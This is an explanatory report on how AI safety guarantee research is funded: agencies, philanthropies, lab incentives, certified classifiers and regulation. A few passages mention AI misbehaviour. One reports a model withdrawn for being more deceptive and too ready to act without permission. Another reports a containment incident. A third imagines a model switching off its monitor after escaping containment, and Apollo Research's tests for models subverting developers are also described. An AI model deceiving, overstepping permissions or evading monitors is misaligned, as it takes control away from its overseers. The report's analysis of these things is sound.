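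The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving all support FAR.AI, a non-profit in Berkeley. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists formal safety cases among the research the money will fund. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. FAR.AI will also spend the money on research into deception, policy work and training, so only part of the $30 million counts as funding for guarantee research.

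Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds, directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025. That figure covers the whole field, with no separate amount for guarantees.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could become a much bigger donor. Model safety is one of four early priorities in its work on "AI resilience", alongside biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes technical alignment as still central but only part of what society needs.

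In August 2026 the OpenAI Foundation was still recruiting its first grantmaker for model safety. The job posting, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, mentions independent testing, industry standards and foundational research, and guarantees could fit under foundational research. The $7.5 million that OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project came from the company, not the foundation.

Paul Christiano, a member of the foundation's board, leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup plan in case current alignment methods fail (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). His knowledge of the subject may help the foundation recognise good theory, but he would have a conflict of interest if the center applied for a grant.

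Some donors fund work that is useful for guarantees but is not about AI safety. Renaissance Philanthropy and the trading firm XTX Markets put $9.2 million into AI tools for mathematics, according to *Announcement AI for Math Fund*. Better tools for writing proofs could make artefact guarantees cheaper, but it would be misleading to count the whole fund as safety spending.

### Dependence on one donor

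The table shows the four non-profits with the clearest published figures.

| Organisation | Announced funding | Known donors |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160m, of which $52m is conditional | Coefficient Giving |
| FAR.AI | over $30m in 2025 | Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, Survival and Flourishing Fund and others |
| LawZero | $30m by June 2025 | Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn and others |
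| Mathematical AI Safety Institute | $10m to start | Coefficient Giving |

Coefficient Giving supplied at least $170 million of this $230 million, or about three-quarters. Its true share is higher because it also gave to FAR.AI and LawZero.

Some beneficiaries of charitable funding worry about relying on it. The University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as calling it a problem that philanthropists fund most AI safety work. He was speaking about a gift from Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation.

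Reliance on a single grantmaker adds risks. Coefficient Giving's priorities can change quickly, as the fall in technical grants outside evaluations between 2022 and 2024 suggests. Resolution could grow to 80 staff and then lose its only source of income. A mistaken judgement at Coefficient Giving could also affect the whole field, since a group it turns down has few other places to ask for tens of millions of dollars. Faster approvals increase this risk because fewer people examine each grant.

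In a small field, grantmakers and applicants often know each other. Coefficient Giving requires staff to disclose conflicts of interest, and its lawyers may recommend an independent reviewer or remove the investigator from the case. These rules address personal ties but help less when everyone involved shares a mistaken view of which research is promising.

Coefficient Giving's main reply is that it is preparing the field for other donors. Few foundations would have given $160 million to a month-old organisation, but more may support it once it has results. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources after showing that partly automated research works. The possible sources it mentions include the OpenAI Foundation and people who will become rich when Anthropic goes public.

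Those donors would make Resolution less dependent on Coefficient Giving but more dependent on the fortunes of AI companies. Resolution chose to stay outside the companies partly so that it could speak out if it found alignment was too hard. A donor whose wealth depends on OpenAI or Anthropic might not welcome that finding. Conditions that protect Resolution's freedom to publish would help, as would a mix of donors with different interests.

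FAR.AI has attracted several large donors, and it argues that this protects its independence and helps it survive changes in funding. For a new organisation, though, finding several donors can take much longer than the six weeks Resolution needed. If each donor waits for another to commit first, the organisation may never start.

Some recipients would have time to adjust if Coefficient Giving withdrew. In its guidance, Coefficient Giving tells one group of recipients that it often provides a final year of funding at the same level when it decides not to renew a grant, though it does not promise to. A year might be long enough for a small theory group to find another donor. An organisation of Resolution's size would find it harder, because only governments, AI companies and a few very rich people could replace that much money.

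## How much is spent in all, and whether money is what is lacking

Public agencies and foundations spent roughly $19–43 million on guarantee research in 2025 and $42–125 million in 2026. These totals cover system guarantees, artefact guarantees and alignment theory, but not what companies spend on their own research. The ranges are wide because most funders publish what they award rather than what they spend, and few report guarantee research separately from other work.

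### From announcements to yearly spending

The estimate counts money in the year researchers use it, which may be well after the funder announces it. In 2026 Coefficient Giving announced $170 million for two theory organisations, ARIA opened its £20 million cybersecurity call, and the Alignment Project made grants that probably included about £17 million for guarantee research. These total about $220 million. But Resolution had only five months of 2026 to spend its grant, and ARIA had not named any cybersecurity winners by early December.

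ARIA has the best figures, because auditors check its accounts. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) gives its spending on "Mathematics for Safe AI", the research area that contained the Safeguarded AI programme, as £2.3 million in the year to March 2025 and £14.6 million in the following year. A quarter of the first figure plus three-quarters of the second gives £11.5 million for calendar 2025, or $15 million at $1.33 to the pound. For 2026, the low estimate of £14.6 million assumes that ARIA kept spending at the 2025–26 rate. The high estimate of £21.7 million spreads the rest of the £59 million evenly over the 21 months to December 2027, when the programme ends.

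The Alignment Project's £27 million is harder to divide by year and by type of research. Its recipients have described grants lasting one or two years, so first-year spending could be between £13.5 million and £27 million. Of the 11 projects classified earlier, two aim for a proof or bound and five for a theory. Applying that combined share, seven of 11, to the whole fund's first-year spending gives $11–23 million for guarantee research in 2026. Even if the 11 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be between 31% and 89%.

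Coefficient Giving doesn't publish a total for its spending on guarantees. Its $40 million call in 2025 covered 21 research areas, including alignment theory and estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour. If every area received the same amount, these two would get $3.8 million in total, or $1.9 million a year over two years. The high estimate, about $7 million a year, applies the same share to all grants from its technical AI safety team, which came to more than $150 million in 2025 according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

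The new theory organisations add to Coefficient Giving's figure for 2026. Resolution adds an estimated $6–33 million for five months of spending. The low estimate assumes that its $108 million base grant lasts four years and that half its work counts as alignment theory. The high estimate counts all its work and assumes that it receives the full $160 million and spends it in two years. Jacob Tsimerman's institute adds $2–3 million if it began spending in September and its $10 million lasts one or two years.

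The low estimate for the National Science Foundation (NSF) includes the six first-round projects that aimed mainly at guarantees, with their grants spread over four years. The high estimate spreads the grants over three years and assumes that NSF also spent the $10 million it planned for a second round.

Both estimates leave out cancelled awards. ARIA's cancelled £18 million machine-learning award, planned for 2026 and 2027, would have added £9 million a year to spending on system guarantees. ARIA moved that money to tooling, so adding the cancelled award to the enlarged tooling budget would count the same £18 million twice. ARIA's other awards are not certain to be paid in full either, because ARIA can stop future payments on any of its research agreements with 60 days' notice.

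To avoid other double counting, the estimate lists pooled money only under the fund that distributes it. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project is listed only under that project, and Open Philanthropy's $5 million for the NSF programme is listed only under NSF. ARIA's contribution to the Alignment Project may still be counted twice, because ARIA's accounts could also include it. ARIA has not published the amount, but it was one of ten backers of a fund that started with £15 million, so the overlap is probably no more than a few million pounds.

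### The estimate

The figures are in millions of dollars, and all are estimates. A dash means that the estimate counts nothing there.

| Funder | System, 2025 | System, 2026 | Artefact, 2025 | Artefact, 2026 | Theory, 2025 | Theory, 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA | 15 | 10–14 | – | 10–14 | – | – | audited accounts, projected from April 2026 |
| Alignment Project | – | 3–7 | – | – | – | 8–16 | total awards and a sample of projects |
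| NSF | 1–4 | 1–4 | – | – | – | – | first-round awards and a planned second round |
| DARPA | 1 + unknown | 1 + unknown | unknown | unknown | – | – | one contract |
| Coefficient Giving | 1–4 | 1–4 | – | – | 1–4 | 8–40 | assumed shares of larger sums |
| Donors to LawZero | 0–10 | 0–20 | – | – | – | – | total raised |
| AI for Math Fund | – | – | 0–5 | 0–5 | – | – | size of the fund |
| **Total without the unknowns** | **18–34** | **16–50** | **0–5** | **10–19** | **1–4** | **16–56** | |

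Spending on theory grew most, from at most $4 million in 2025 to at least $16 million in 2026. Spending on system guarantees may not have grown at all. The split of ARIA's 2026 spending between system and artefact guarantees is a guess, because the same tools serve both. The estimate puts all of ARIA's 2025 spending under system guarantees, since ARIA was then designing the tools for gatekeepers.

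The ranges in two rows start at zero because it is debatable whether the work counts. LawZero's system would rely on estimated probabilities of harm rather than justified bounds, and the AI for Math Fund supports proof tools for any subject.

The biggest gap in the spending figures is DARPA's share. Its only known AI Quantified contract is Kitware's, worth $3.7 million, or about $1.2 million a year if it covers both phases. DARPA expected to make several awards, and ten of that size would cost $12 million a year. Ten awards at the maximum size under its newer CLARA programme would cost another $10 million a year. DARPA could therefore be spending as much as ARIA, not counting its work on verified software.

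The table also omits some smaller or less clearly related work. ARIA's Scaling Trust programme offers £2–3 million each to research centres that turn "empirical security into provable guarantees", according to its notice for applicants, *ARIA Scaling Trust*. By March 2026, ARIA had spent only £0.3 million on the research area containing that programme. ARIA has since moved Safeguarded AI into the same area, so next year's accounts may appear to show a collapse in spending on mathematics for safe AI when the spending has only been reclassified. University salaries and ordinary research grants in mathematics and computer science also support some of this work, but nobody has worked out how much.

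### How other estimates divide the money

Published estimates of AI safety spending use simpler methods, and none has a separate category for guarantees. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* adds up donations from the field's main funds. It also cites two earlier estimates, one of about $40 million from the effective altruism movement in 2019 and another of $10–50 million spent on reducing AI risk in 2020. Adding up donations works reasonably well for philanthropy, but it would miss ARIA, which accounts for most of the low total for 2025.

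*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* covers the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave about $34 million in 2025, 86% of it to work on AI. It assigns each of the 89 organisations recommended for grants to one or two cause areas, based on their websites. This method can separate AI from biosecurity, but it would work badly for guarantees. FAR.AI, for example, works on formal safety cases alongside much else, so counting whole organisations would include either far too much of its budget or none of it. The breakdown posted on LessWrong in 2024 classifies individual grants, mostly by their names. That is closer to the method used for the Alignment Project here, but a grant's name may not show whether the researchers intend to prove anything.

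Double counting is a growing problem for all such estimates. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organization directed more than $200 million that year from donors other than Good Ventures, across all its causes. If those donors publish their own totals, adding them to Coefficient Giving's will count some grants twice.

### Compared with safety giving and data centres

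Coefficient Giving's commitments allow the most direct comparison with other safety work, because both figures come from one funder and use the same accounting. On the assumptions above, it committed about $4–14 million to guarantee research in 2025, or 1–4% of the $351 million it committed to technical safety, security and field-building. In 2026, the two new theory organisations alone account for about 6% of an expected $1 billion if half of Resolution's base grant is counted, or 17% if the whole grant is. Theory's share has therefore risen sharply, mostly because of one decision.

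The same $4–14 million is a larger share, 3–10%, of the technical safety team's 2025 grants, which do not include all the security and field-building work.

Guarantee research receives far less money than data centres. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made about $410 billion in capital investments in 2025, according to a 2026 report by Tom's Hardware. Their plans for 2026, which Fortune reported in October, total as much as $740 billion. For each dollar that went to guarantee research in 2025, these four companies invested between $9,500 and $22,000. For 2026 the range is about $5,900 to $17,600.

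These ratios show that society can afford more of this research. One-thousandth of the $740 billion would pay for almost six years of it at the high estimate for 2026. But the ratios don't show how much guarantee research there should be. Most of the capital spending buys buildings and chips that the companies expect customers to pay for, while a mathematician may need little more than a salary and access to a good model. If the companies doubled their investment, guarantee research would look half as well funded by comparison, even if its own funding stayed the same.

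### What rejected applications show

The Alignment Project turned down more than 90% of its applicants, but that alone is not strong evidence that more money would do much good. The rejection rate doesn't show how many of the rejected projects were worth funding. Two funds that each receive 800 applications and make 60 grants both reject 92.5%, but one might have received only 60 good applications and funded them all, while the other received 200 and ran out of money with 140 good projects unfunded. Some of the teams the Alignment Project rejected may also have found money elsewhere.

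Whether a fund spent everything it had is more informative. The UK AI Security Institute awarded over £27 million, at least as much as it had said was available. When a fund stops making grants because it has run out of money, the best project it rejects is probably almost as good as the weakest one it supports.

The 41 proposals that were shortlisted but did not win are the best candidates for good work that the fund turned down. Supporting all of them at the average grant of £450,000 would have cost about £18 million. Expert reviewers examined them in detail, so some must have failed on merit. If half were good enough, and guarantee research made up the same share of them as of the publicised winners, the fund turned down about £6 million of good guarantee research. That is a substantial sum for this field, but no more than a few per cent of what Coefficient Giving announced for AI safety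 in 2026.

### Money that ARIA has not spent

ARIA's experience suggests that money is not what is lacking. By March 2026 it had spent £16.9 million on mathematics for safe AI, less than 30% of Safeguarded AI's £59 million, although half of the programme's time had gone. To use the rest by the end of 2027, it would have to spend £2 million a month, compared with £1.2 million a month in 2025–26. Research programmes usually start slowly because teams need time to hire people. Still, ARIA did not have to turn down good proposals in this period for lack of money.

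Money can go unspent even when there is good work to fund. ARIA used £152.3 million of the £183.9 million it was authorised to spend across all its work in 2025–26, and says it does not try to spend up to the limit. The cancelled £18 million award is also weak evidence of a shortage of teams, because David Dalrymple mainly doubted how much the money would add to the frontier labs' own progress. What the money would add is the right test for a funder, even if his forecast turns out to be wrong.

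ARIA has found uses for more money among groups it already funded. Between April and June 2026, it added £11.8 million to five agreements held by HASH, Galois, Ink & Switch and two organisations in the Topos group, all of which work on formal methods or related mathematics. In the same period it signed only one new award over £25,000 that it labelled as mathematics for safe AI, a £202,324 grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If ARIA judged these teams correctly, they could have used more money earlier. But extending an existing agreement is much easier than finding and assessing a new team, so the pattern may partly reflect how much time ARIA's staff had.

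The cybersecurity call will be a better test. Ammann planned from the start to accept blue-team applications until the end of 2026, so the fact that it is still open is not evidence that it failed to attract good teams. If ARIA ends up funding three teams rather than six and leaves part of the £20 million unspent, that would suggest that too few teams can do the work to the standard ARIA wants.

### When grantmakers are the limit

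Coefficient Giving says that a lack of staff time is the main thing that stops it from increasing its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. A shortage of grantmakers' time may leave good teams without funding even when money is available, whereas a shortage of researchers may leave a funder with nobody to fund, even if it has plenty of time and money.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post by a Coefficient Giving staff member, makes the case for the first shortage. According to the post, a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and hiring one fewer usually delays that money by another year. Coefficient Giving had also closed a call for proposals to free staff for other work, and it extended its own application deadline because too few people had applied. The post is a job advertisement,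 so its writer had a reason to make the vacancies sound important, but these two decisions are hard to explain if staff were plentiful.

A sceptical commenter named five AI safety organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. He argued that if the Survival and Flourishing Fund can give away millions using temporary grantmakers who work for a month or two, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same. The staff member replied that a good organisation may have a funding gap because it wants a wider range of donors, because its next project falls below Coefficient Giving's standard, or because nobody has had time to look at it again. The second reason is a judgement about value, and only the last is a shortage of staff. None of the five organisations works mainly on guarantees, so the exchange is more relevant to AI safety in general than to guarantees.

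A shortage of grantmakers probably harms guarantee research more than it harms most other safety work. The Alignment Project's average grant is about $600,000. One person would have to complete about 50 grants of that size a year, or nearly one a week, to distribute $30 million. A single grant to a large organisation distributes the same amount with much less work. Mathematicians who need two salaries and some computing time therefore take a lot of work to assess relative to the funding they need, and a grantmaker who does not know their subject needs even longer.

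In 2026 Coefficient Giving had more money than its staff could assign, while the UK AI Security Institute had assessed proposals that it had no money to fund. Coefficient Giving is not on the institute's list of the Alignment Project's backers. It may have had good reasons to stay out, such as doubts about the remaining proposals or a preference for backing the institute's former staff at Resolution. But Coefficient Giving was short of staff, and few ways of supporting small teams take less staff time than funding proposals that other experts have already assessed.

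Money can also somewhat ease the shortage of researchers. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to offer higher salaries and buy more computing power. Higher salaries may attract people from companies, but they may also just move researchers between safety groups. Resolution's grant reflects the same uncertainty, since the conditional part depends partly on how well Resolution hires.

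The evidence for a shortage of money is strongest for small projects in alignment theory, where the Alignment Project ran out of funds with assessed proposals still on its list. It is weaker for artefact guarantees, since ARIA still has money to award. System guarantees are harder to judge, because ARIA withdrew its largest offer before anyone could see how good the applications were. A second Alignment Project round would have helped to settle the question for theory. Winners as strong as the first 60 would have shown that the field could absorb more money, while a marked drop in quality would have suggested that the first round had already reached most of the people ready to do the work.

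## Why AI companies pay for little of it

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have an obvious use for safety guarantees because they suffer when their systems misbehave. They also have far more money than the agencies and foundations that pay for most guarantee research. But a lab that paid for the research would bear the whole cost, while much of the benefit would go to its rivals and the public.

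### A lab's calculation

A lab's gain from developing a guarantee and using it is roughly

G = B + F − R − T − D

B is what the guarantee is worth to the lab in extra sales, fewer accidents and a better reputation. F is the penalty the lab avoids, such as a fine or a ban on selling its model. R is the cost of the research. T is the extra running costs and lost performance that come from making the system safer, and D is the resulting delay. Together, T and D make up the safety tax. The formula leaves out what other people gain.

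In a hypothetical example, a method costs $100 million to develop and is worth $60 million to each of five labs. Its total value is $300 million, three times its cost. But once one lab has the method, the others can learn it by reading the paper or hiring the researchers. A lab that paid for it alone would spend $100 million to gain $60 million, so no lab does.

If all five labs split the cost, each comes out $40 million ahead. Even if only two split it, each of them gains $10 million. But every lab would rather be one of the three that pay nothing and gain $60 million, so all five may wait for another to start. A contract that takes effect only if all five sign would solve this, because a lab that refused would get nothing.

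Now suppose that using the method delays each new model by three months. A lab that is late while its rivals are on time loses $150 million in revenue, net of the costs it saves. If all five labs are late, customers can't switch to a rival that is on time, so most of them buy later and each lab loses only $30 million. The table shows the result for a lab that uses the method, in millions of dollars.

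| Arrangement | Value to the lab | Research | Delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab pays, no delay | 60 | −100 | 0 | −40 |
| Five labs share the cost, no delay | 60 | −20 | 0 | 40 |
| One lab pays and is the only one delayed | 60 | −100 | −150 | −190 |
| Five labs share the cost, but only one uses the method | 60 | −20 | −150 | −110 |
| Five labs share the cost, and a law makes all of them use the method | 60 | −20 | −30 | 10 |
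| A law makes all five use the method, and each does its own research | 60 | −100 | −30 | −70 |

Joint funding deals with the cost of research but not the delay. Even with the research paid for, the only lab to use the method would lose another $90 million, so the method might go unused. Labs that foresaw this would have no reason to fund the research.

A legal requirement deals with the delay if it covers every serious rival and the penalty is large enough. If the fine were less than $90 million, a lab that expected its rivals to ignore the rule would do better to ignore it too. The law works best alongside joint funding, because the five labs might otherwise spend a total of $500 million on research that they could fund together for $100 million.

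### What the labs publish

Labs do not usually publish budgets for each kind of safety research, but they do publish papers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about making better use of human feedback in training, 19 about interpretability, ten about robustness and nine about evaluations. Only two were about "safety by design", the category that includes guarantees.

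The true number of papers on guarantees could be slightly lower, because safety by design also covers attempts to define ideas such as agency precisely and to model AI on the human brain. It could also be slightly higher, because Delaney and colleagues put debate between AI systems under human feedback, so some alignment theory may be in that category.

Counting papers also misses research that companies keep private, especially if it would help a competitor, and the count stops before AI models became good at writing proofs. *How much of AI labs research is safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, counts the labs' more recent output. Its main weakness, which the post acknowledges, is that it counts every publication equally, although a typical publication is quite different at each company.

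Still, the free-rider problem cannot explain a gap as large as 19 papers to two. The labs fund interpretability research even though rivals can use it, once published, as easily as they could use a published theorem. The explanation must lie mostly in the other terms of the formula.

Delaney and colleagues looked at how each kind of research affects a company's reputation, its ability to meet regulations and the usefulness of its products. Safety by design did badly on all three. It is speculative and long-term, it gets little public attention, and regulators cannot easily require it before it works. It is also unlikely to improve current products, and demonstrably safe systems may at first be simpler and less capable. In the formula, B is small, F is close to zero and T may be large.

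Researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, but unlike quantitative guarantees, it also makes chatbots more helpful, so companies would want it even if they cared nothing for safety. Laws may create demand for interpretability, because many governments have considered requiring AI systems to explain important decisions.

Delaney and colleagues concluded that safety by design might progress slowly without outside money. They were somewhat reassured by ARIA's £59 million, which they expected to draw plenty of attention to the subject whatever the companies did. ARIA has since moved much of that money to tools and verified software, so the companies' lack of interest matters more now than it did in 2024.

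### What the labs say about competition

OpenAI has itself complained of the delay problem. In September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. It wants common standards so that companies that take more precautions do not fall behind. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI also expects international standards to help solve "collective action problems", economists' term for situations like the one in the table.

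Concern about competitors has also shaped OpenAI's safety policy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company's April 2025 revision allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk did not increase. A lab with such a policy may drop a costly safeguard because a less careful rival never adopted it.

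But labs sometimes accept delay. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security requirements caused significant costs and delays to research. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. OpenAI also cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was more deceptive than its predecessor and too ready to act without permission.

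OpenAI's August pause followed a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says the incident showed that it could not rely on isolation alone to contain its systems. Doing nothing looks riskier after a visible failure, so a delay that seemed too expensive in June may seem sensible in August. The cost of a delay also depends on how far ahead the company is. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, argued that Anthropic was able to hold back its next large models because it was clearly ahead. In the illustration, a lab with a long lead might lose much less than $150 million by being late.

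OpenAI used its delays to improve containment, monitoring and training, and it could apply those improvements within weeks. A guarantee that needed years of research would not have helped it restart a training run in August.

AI companies have begun to work together on safety, though not on guarantees in particular. Several contribute to the Alignment Project. DARPA is setting up a forum in which companies, universities and government agencies will fund and manage AI Forge's projects, on the theory that companies can share research before they compete over it. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a body for safety standards by early 2027.

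Competition law may limit how far the companies can cooperate. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that lawyers have warned that American authorities could treat coordination between the big labs as an agreement to restrict output. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the government to consider an exemption for safety work, while OpenAI's head of policy thinks none is necessary. Sharing the cost of a mathematical result probably carries less legal risk than agreeing to release products late. The law is therefore most likely to obstruct agreements to delay releases, the part of the problem that joint funding cannot solve.

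The labs may also be asking for common rules out of self-interest. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, argues that the leading labs could use tougher standards to protect their lead, since they would be writing the rules for everyone else. The same objection would apply to a numerical target that only the richest companies could afford to meet.

### What certified models cost

The safety tax is easiest to measure for image classifiers, the AI systems for which researchers have worked longest on proofs. A certified classifier gives a label, a radius, and a proof that no change to the image smaller than that radius can change the label.

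Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain the cheapest method. The designers build the network so that its scores cannot change faster than a known rate L, the same kind of limit that DARPA suggests for predicting test results. The certified radius is then

r = (s₁ − s₂) / (L√2)

where s₁ is the score of the winning label and s₂ is the score of the runner-up. If L is 1 and the two scores are 0.9 and 0.5, the radius is about 0.28. The network has to run only once to produce both the answer and the certificate.

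These networks lose accuracy because their output is forced to change slowly as the input changes, which makes it harder for them to tell similar things apart. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained the largest networks of this kind so far, with up to two billion adjustable parameters. They tested the networks on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and trained separate versions for small and large radii.

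| Certified radius | Correct labels | Correct labels with a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The best ordinary classifiers label about 90% of ImageNet correctly, so even the smaller guarantee lowers accuracy by roughly 33 percentage points. It also covers only very small changes. If each colour value in an image runs from 0 to 1, changing one value in one pixel by 0.14 reaches the limit of the guaranteed radius. Few customers would accept a much less accurate product in return for protection against such small changes.

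This penalty is shrinking, however. The best comparable network from 2025 labelled 49.3% of the images correctly and certified 37.6% at the smaller radius. It had 86 million parameters. The new one has about 23 times as many, but each pass through the training data takes only 1.7 times as long because Hu and colleagues found a way to limit the network's rate of change with less computation. On CIFAR-10, an easier test with ten categories, their best network labels 92.7% of images correctly and certifies 81.7%.

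More data also helps, but the amount needed grows quickly. On CIFAR-10, doubling the training set raises certified accuracy by about 5%, according to research that Brau and colleagues cite. If the trend continued, a 20% improvement would require 16 times as much data.

None of this yet applies to the labs' main products, language models. These are transformers, networks built around a mechanism called attention, which lets each word affect how the model processes the others. Standard attention has no limit on how quickly its output can change as its input changes. Researchers have designed versions with such a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of the best image classifiers.

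Another method, randomised smoothing, works with any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. The guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence, and a vote over 1,000 copies takes about 1,000 times as much computing as a single answer.

A buyer would also need to understand that a certified answer can be stable but wrong, and that the certifying program can have faults of its own. Brau and colleagues describe a project that used formal verification to examine one such program and found errors that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the program certified over 98% of the test images, even though small changes within the supposedly safe radius could still fool the model.

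OpenAI's monitoring system shows how much cheaper the alternatives to quantitative guarantees can be. It monitors models as they use tools and sends suspicious activity to automated investigators. Help Net Security reports that this adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. That is a substantial expense for a company of OpenAI's size, but the system does not make the models less accurate, and it works on the models OpenAI sells. It does not provide an upper bound on how much misbehaviour the monitors miss.

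Most of the extra cost of verified software comes before the product is finished, in the labour of writing specifications and proofs, and AI is making the proofs much cheaper. The pilots who flew DARPA's secured helicopter noticed no difference from the ordinary version, so the loss of performance must have been small. This helps explain why artefact guarantees attract commercial money and system guarantees mostly do not.

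### Rules without a number

A large safety tax does not stop companies from meeting a safety standard if they cannot sell the product otherwise. Civil airliners must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours, so a fleet that flew ten million hours a year would expect less than one in a century. A manufacturer cannot sell an aircraft without showing that its design meets this limit, so F is as large as the whole business. Its suppliers must also provide evidence, which creates paying customers for reliability research.

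Even in aviation, regulators control software faults mainly through rules on how companies develop and check their programs, and do not apply numerical safety targets to those faults. Requiring aviation-style numbers for AI would therefore mean requiring something that aviation does not require of software.

No comparable number applies to general AI models. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but it does not set a maximum probability of harm. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, does not set one either. According to the technology site TensorFeed, the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework showing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk.

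OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with both laws. It counts a risk as systemic if a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage in one incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. This is a fairly precise definition of H, the harm in a quantitative guarantee, but it omits ε, the highest acceptable probability of that harm. A company could accept an annual chance of one in a thousand or one in a million and comply with the same rule.

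The companies' own policies are similar. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in 2025, forbids releasing a highly capable model until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments that appear across the industry, such as when to run evaluations and when to halt development. These commitments mostly depend on what a model can do, and a lab can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability without calculating any probabilities.

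The safety cases that OpenAI introduced in 2026 could have included calculated failure rates, as safety cases in some other industries do. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called such documents an "aspirational north star". The company said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as safety cases for aircraft or nuclear power, because models behave in ways developers did not foresee at each new level of ability. Its guidelines cover matters such as containment, monitoring, written dissents and approval by senior staff. Mowshowitz's summary of them includes no numerical target.

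OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. Reviewers decide whether the combined protections are enough for the model's abilities and access. OpenAI says the requirements slow its releases, so it already accepts part of the burden of a safety standard, but it has not committed to any particular level of risk.

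Outside assessors will test some of the claims. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes an agreement for a team from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, to work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. A reviewer can accept or reject each of these claims without a number.

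No law or customer currently obliges OpenAI to pay for guarantee research, which would justify numerical limits on the risk of harm. Suppose a model attempts something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, the monitor misses one attempt in 100, and the containment fails to stop one in 100 of those. If the failures are independent, harm occurs once in 100 million tasks. But if the model could switch off the monitor after escaping containment, the failures would be dependent, and the real rate could be far higher. A company that had to defend such a figure would need people who could justify a limit on each part's failure rate and on how often the parts fail together.

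Pending bills would mostly create demand for testing. OpenAI supports a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would make labs submit new models to independent evaluators. It also backs two California bills, one on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. If these bills pass, labs will spend more on evaluations to comply with them.

Regulators cannot sensibly require a bound that nobody knows how to calculate, and labs have little reason to find out how until somebody requires one. A government could break this deadlock by paying for the early research and setting a target only once a method works. Another option is to begin with narrow systems for which world models already exist, such as a controller for a power grid.

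### Why investors pay for verified software

Private investors have put much more money into companies that use formal proof. Three of these companies have raised just over $500 million in the rounds shown here.

| Company | Money raised | Latest valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | $75m in 2024, $100m and $120m in 2025 | $1.45bn |
| Axiom Math | $200m in March 2026 | $1.6bn |
| Lanyon AI | $10.6m in August 2026 | not published |

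The figures for Harmonic come from SVDaily's *Harmonic Raises $120 Million Series C* (2025). Harmonic raised $220 million in 2025, between five and 12 times what public agencies and foundations are estimated to have spent on all guarantee research that year. The comparison slightly overstates the investors' contribution, because a company may take years to spend what it raises.

Harmonic and Axiom both began with mathematics, and their systems write computer-checked proofs in Lean. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's AI agents recently translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,650 pages on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of checked code. Few people would pay much for such a translation by itself, but investors expect the same skill to be worth far more when applied to software.

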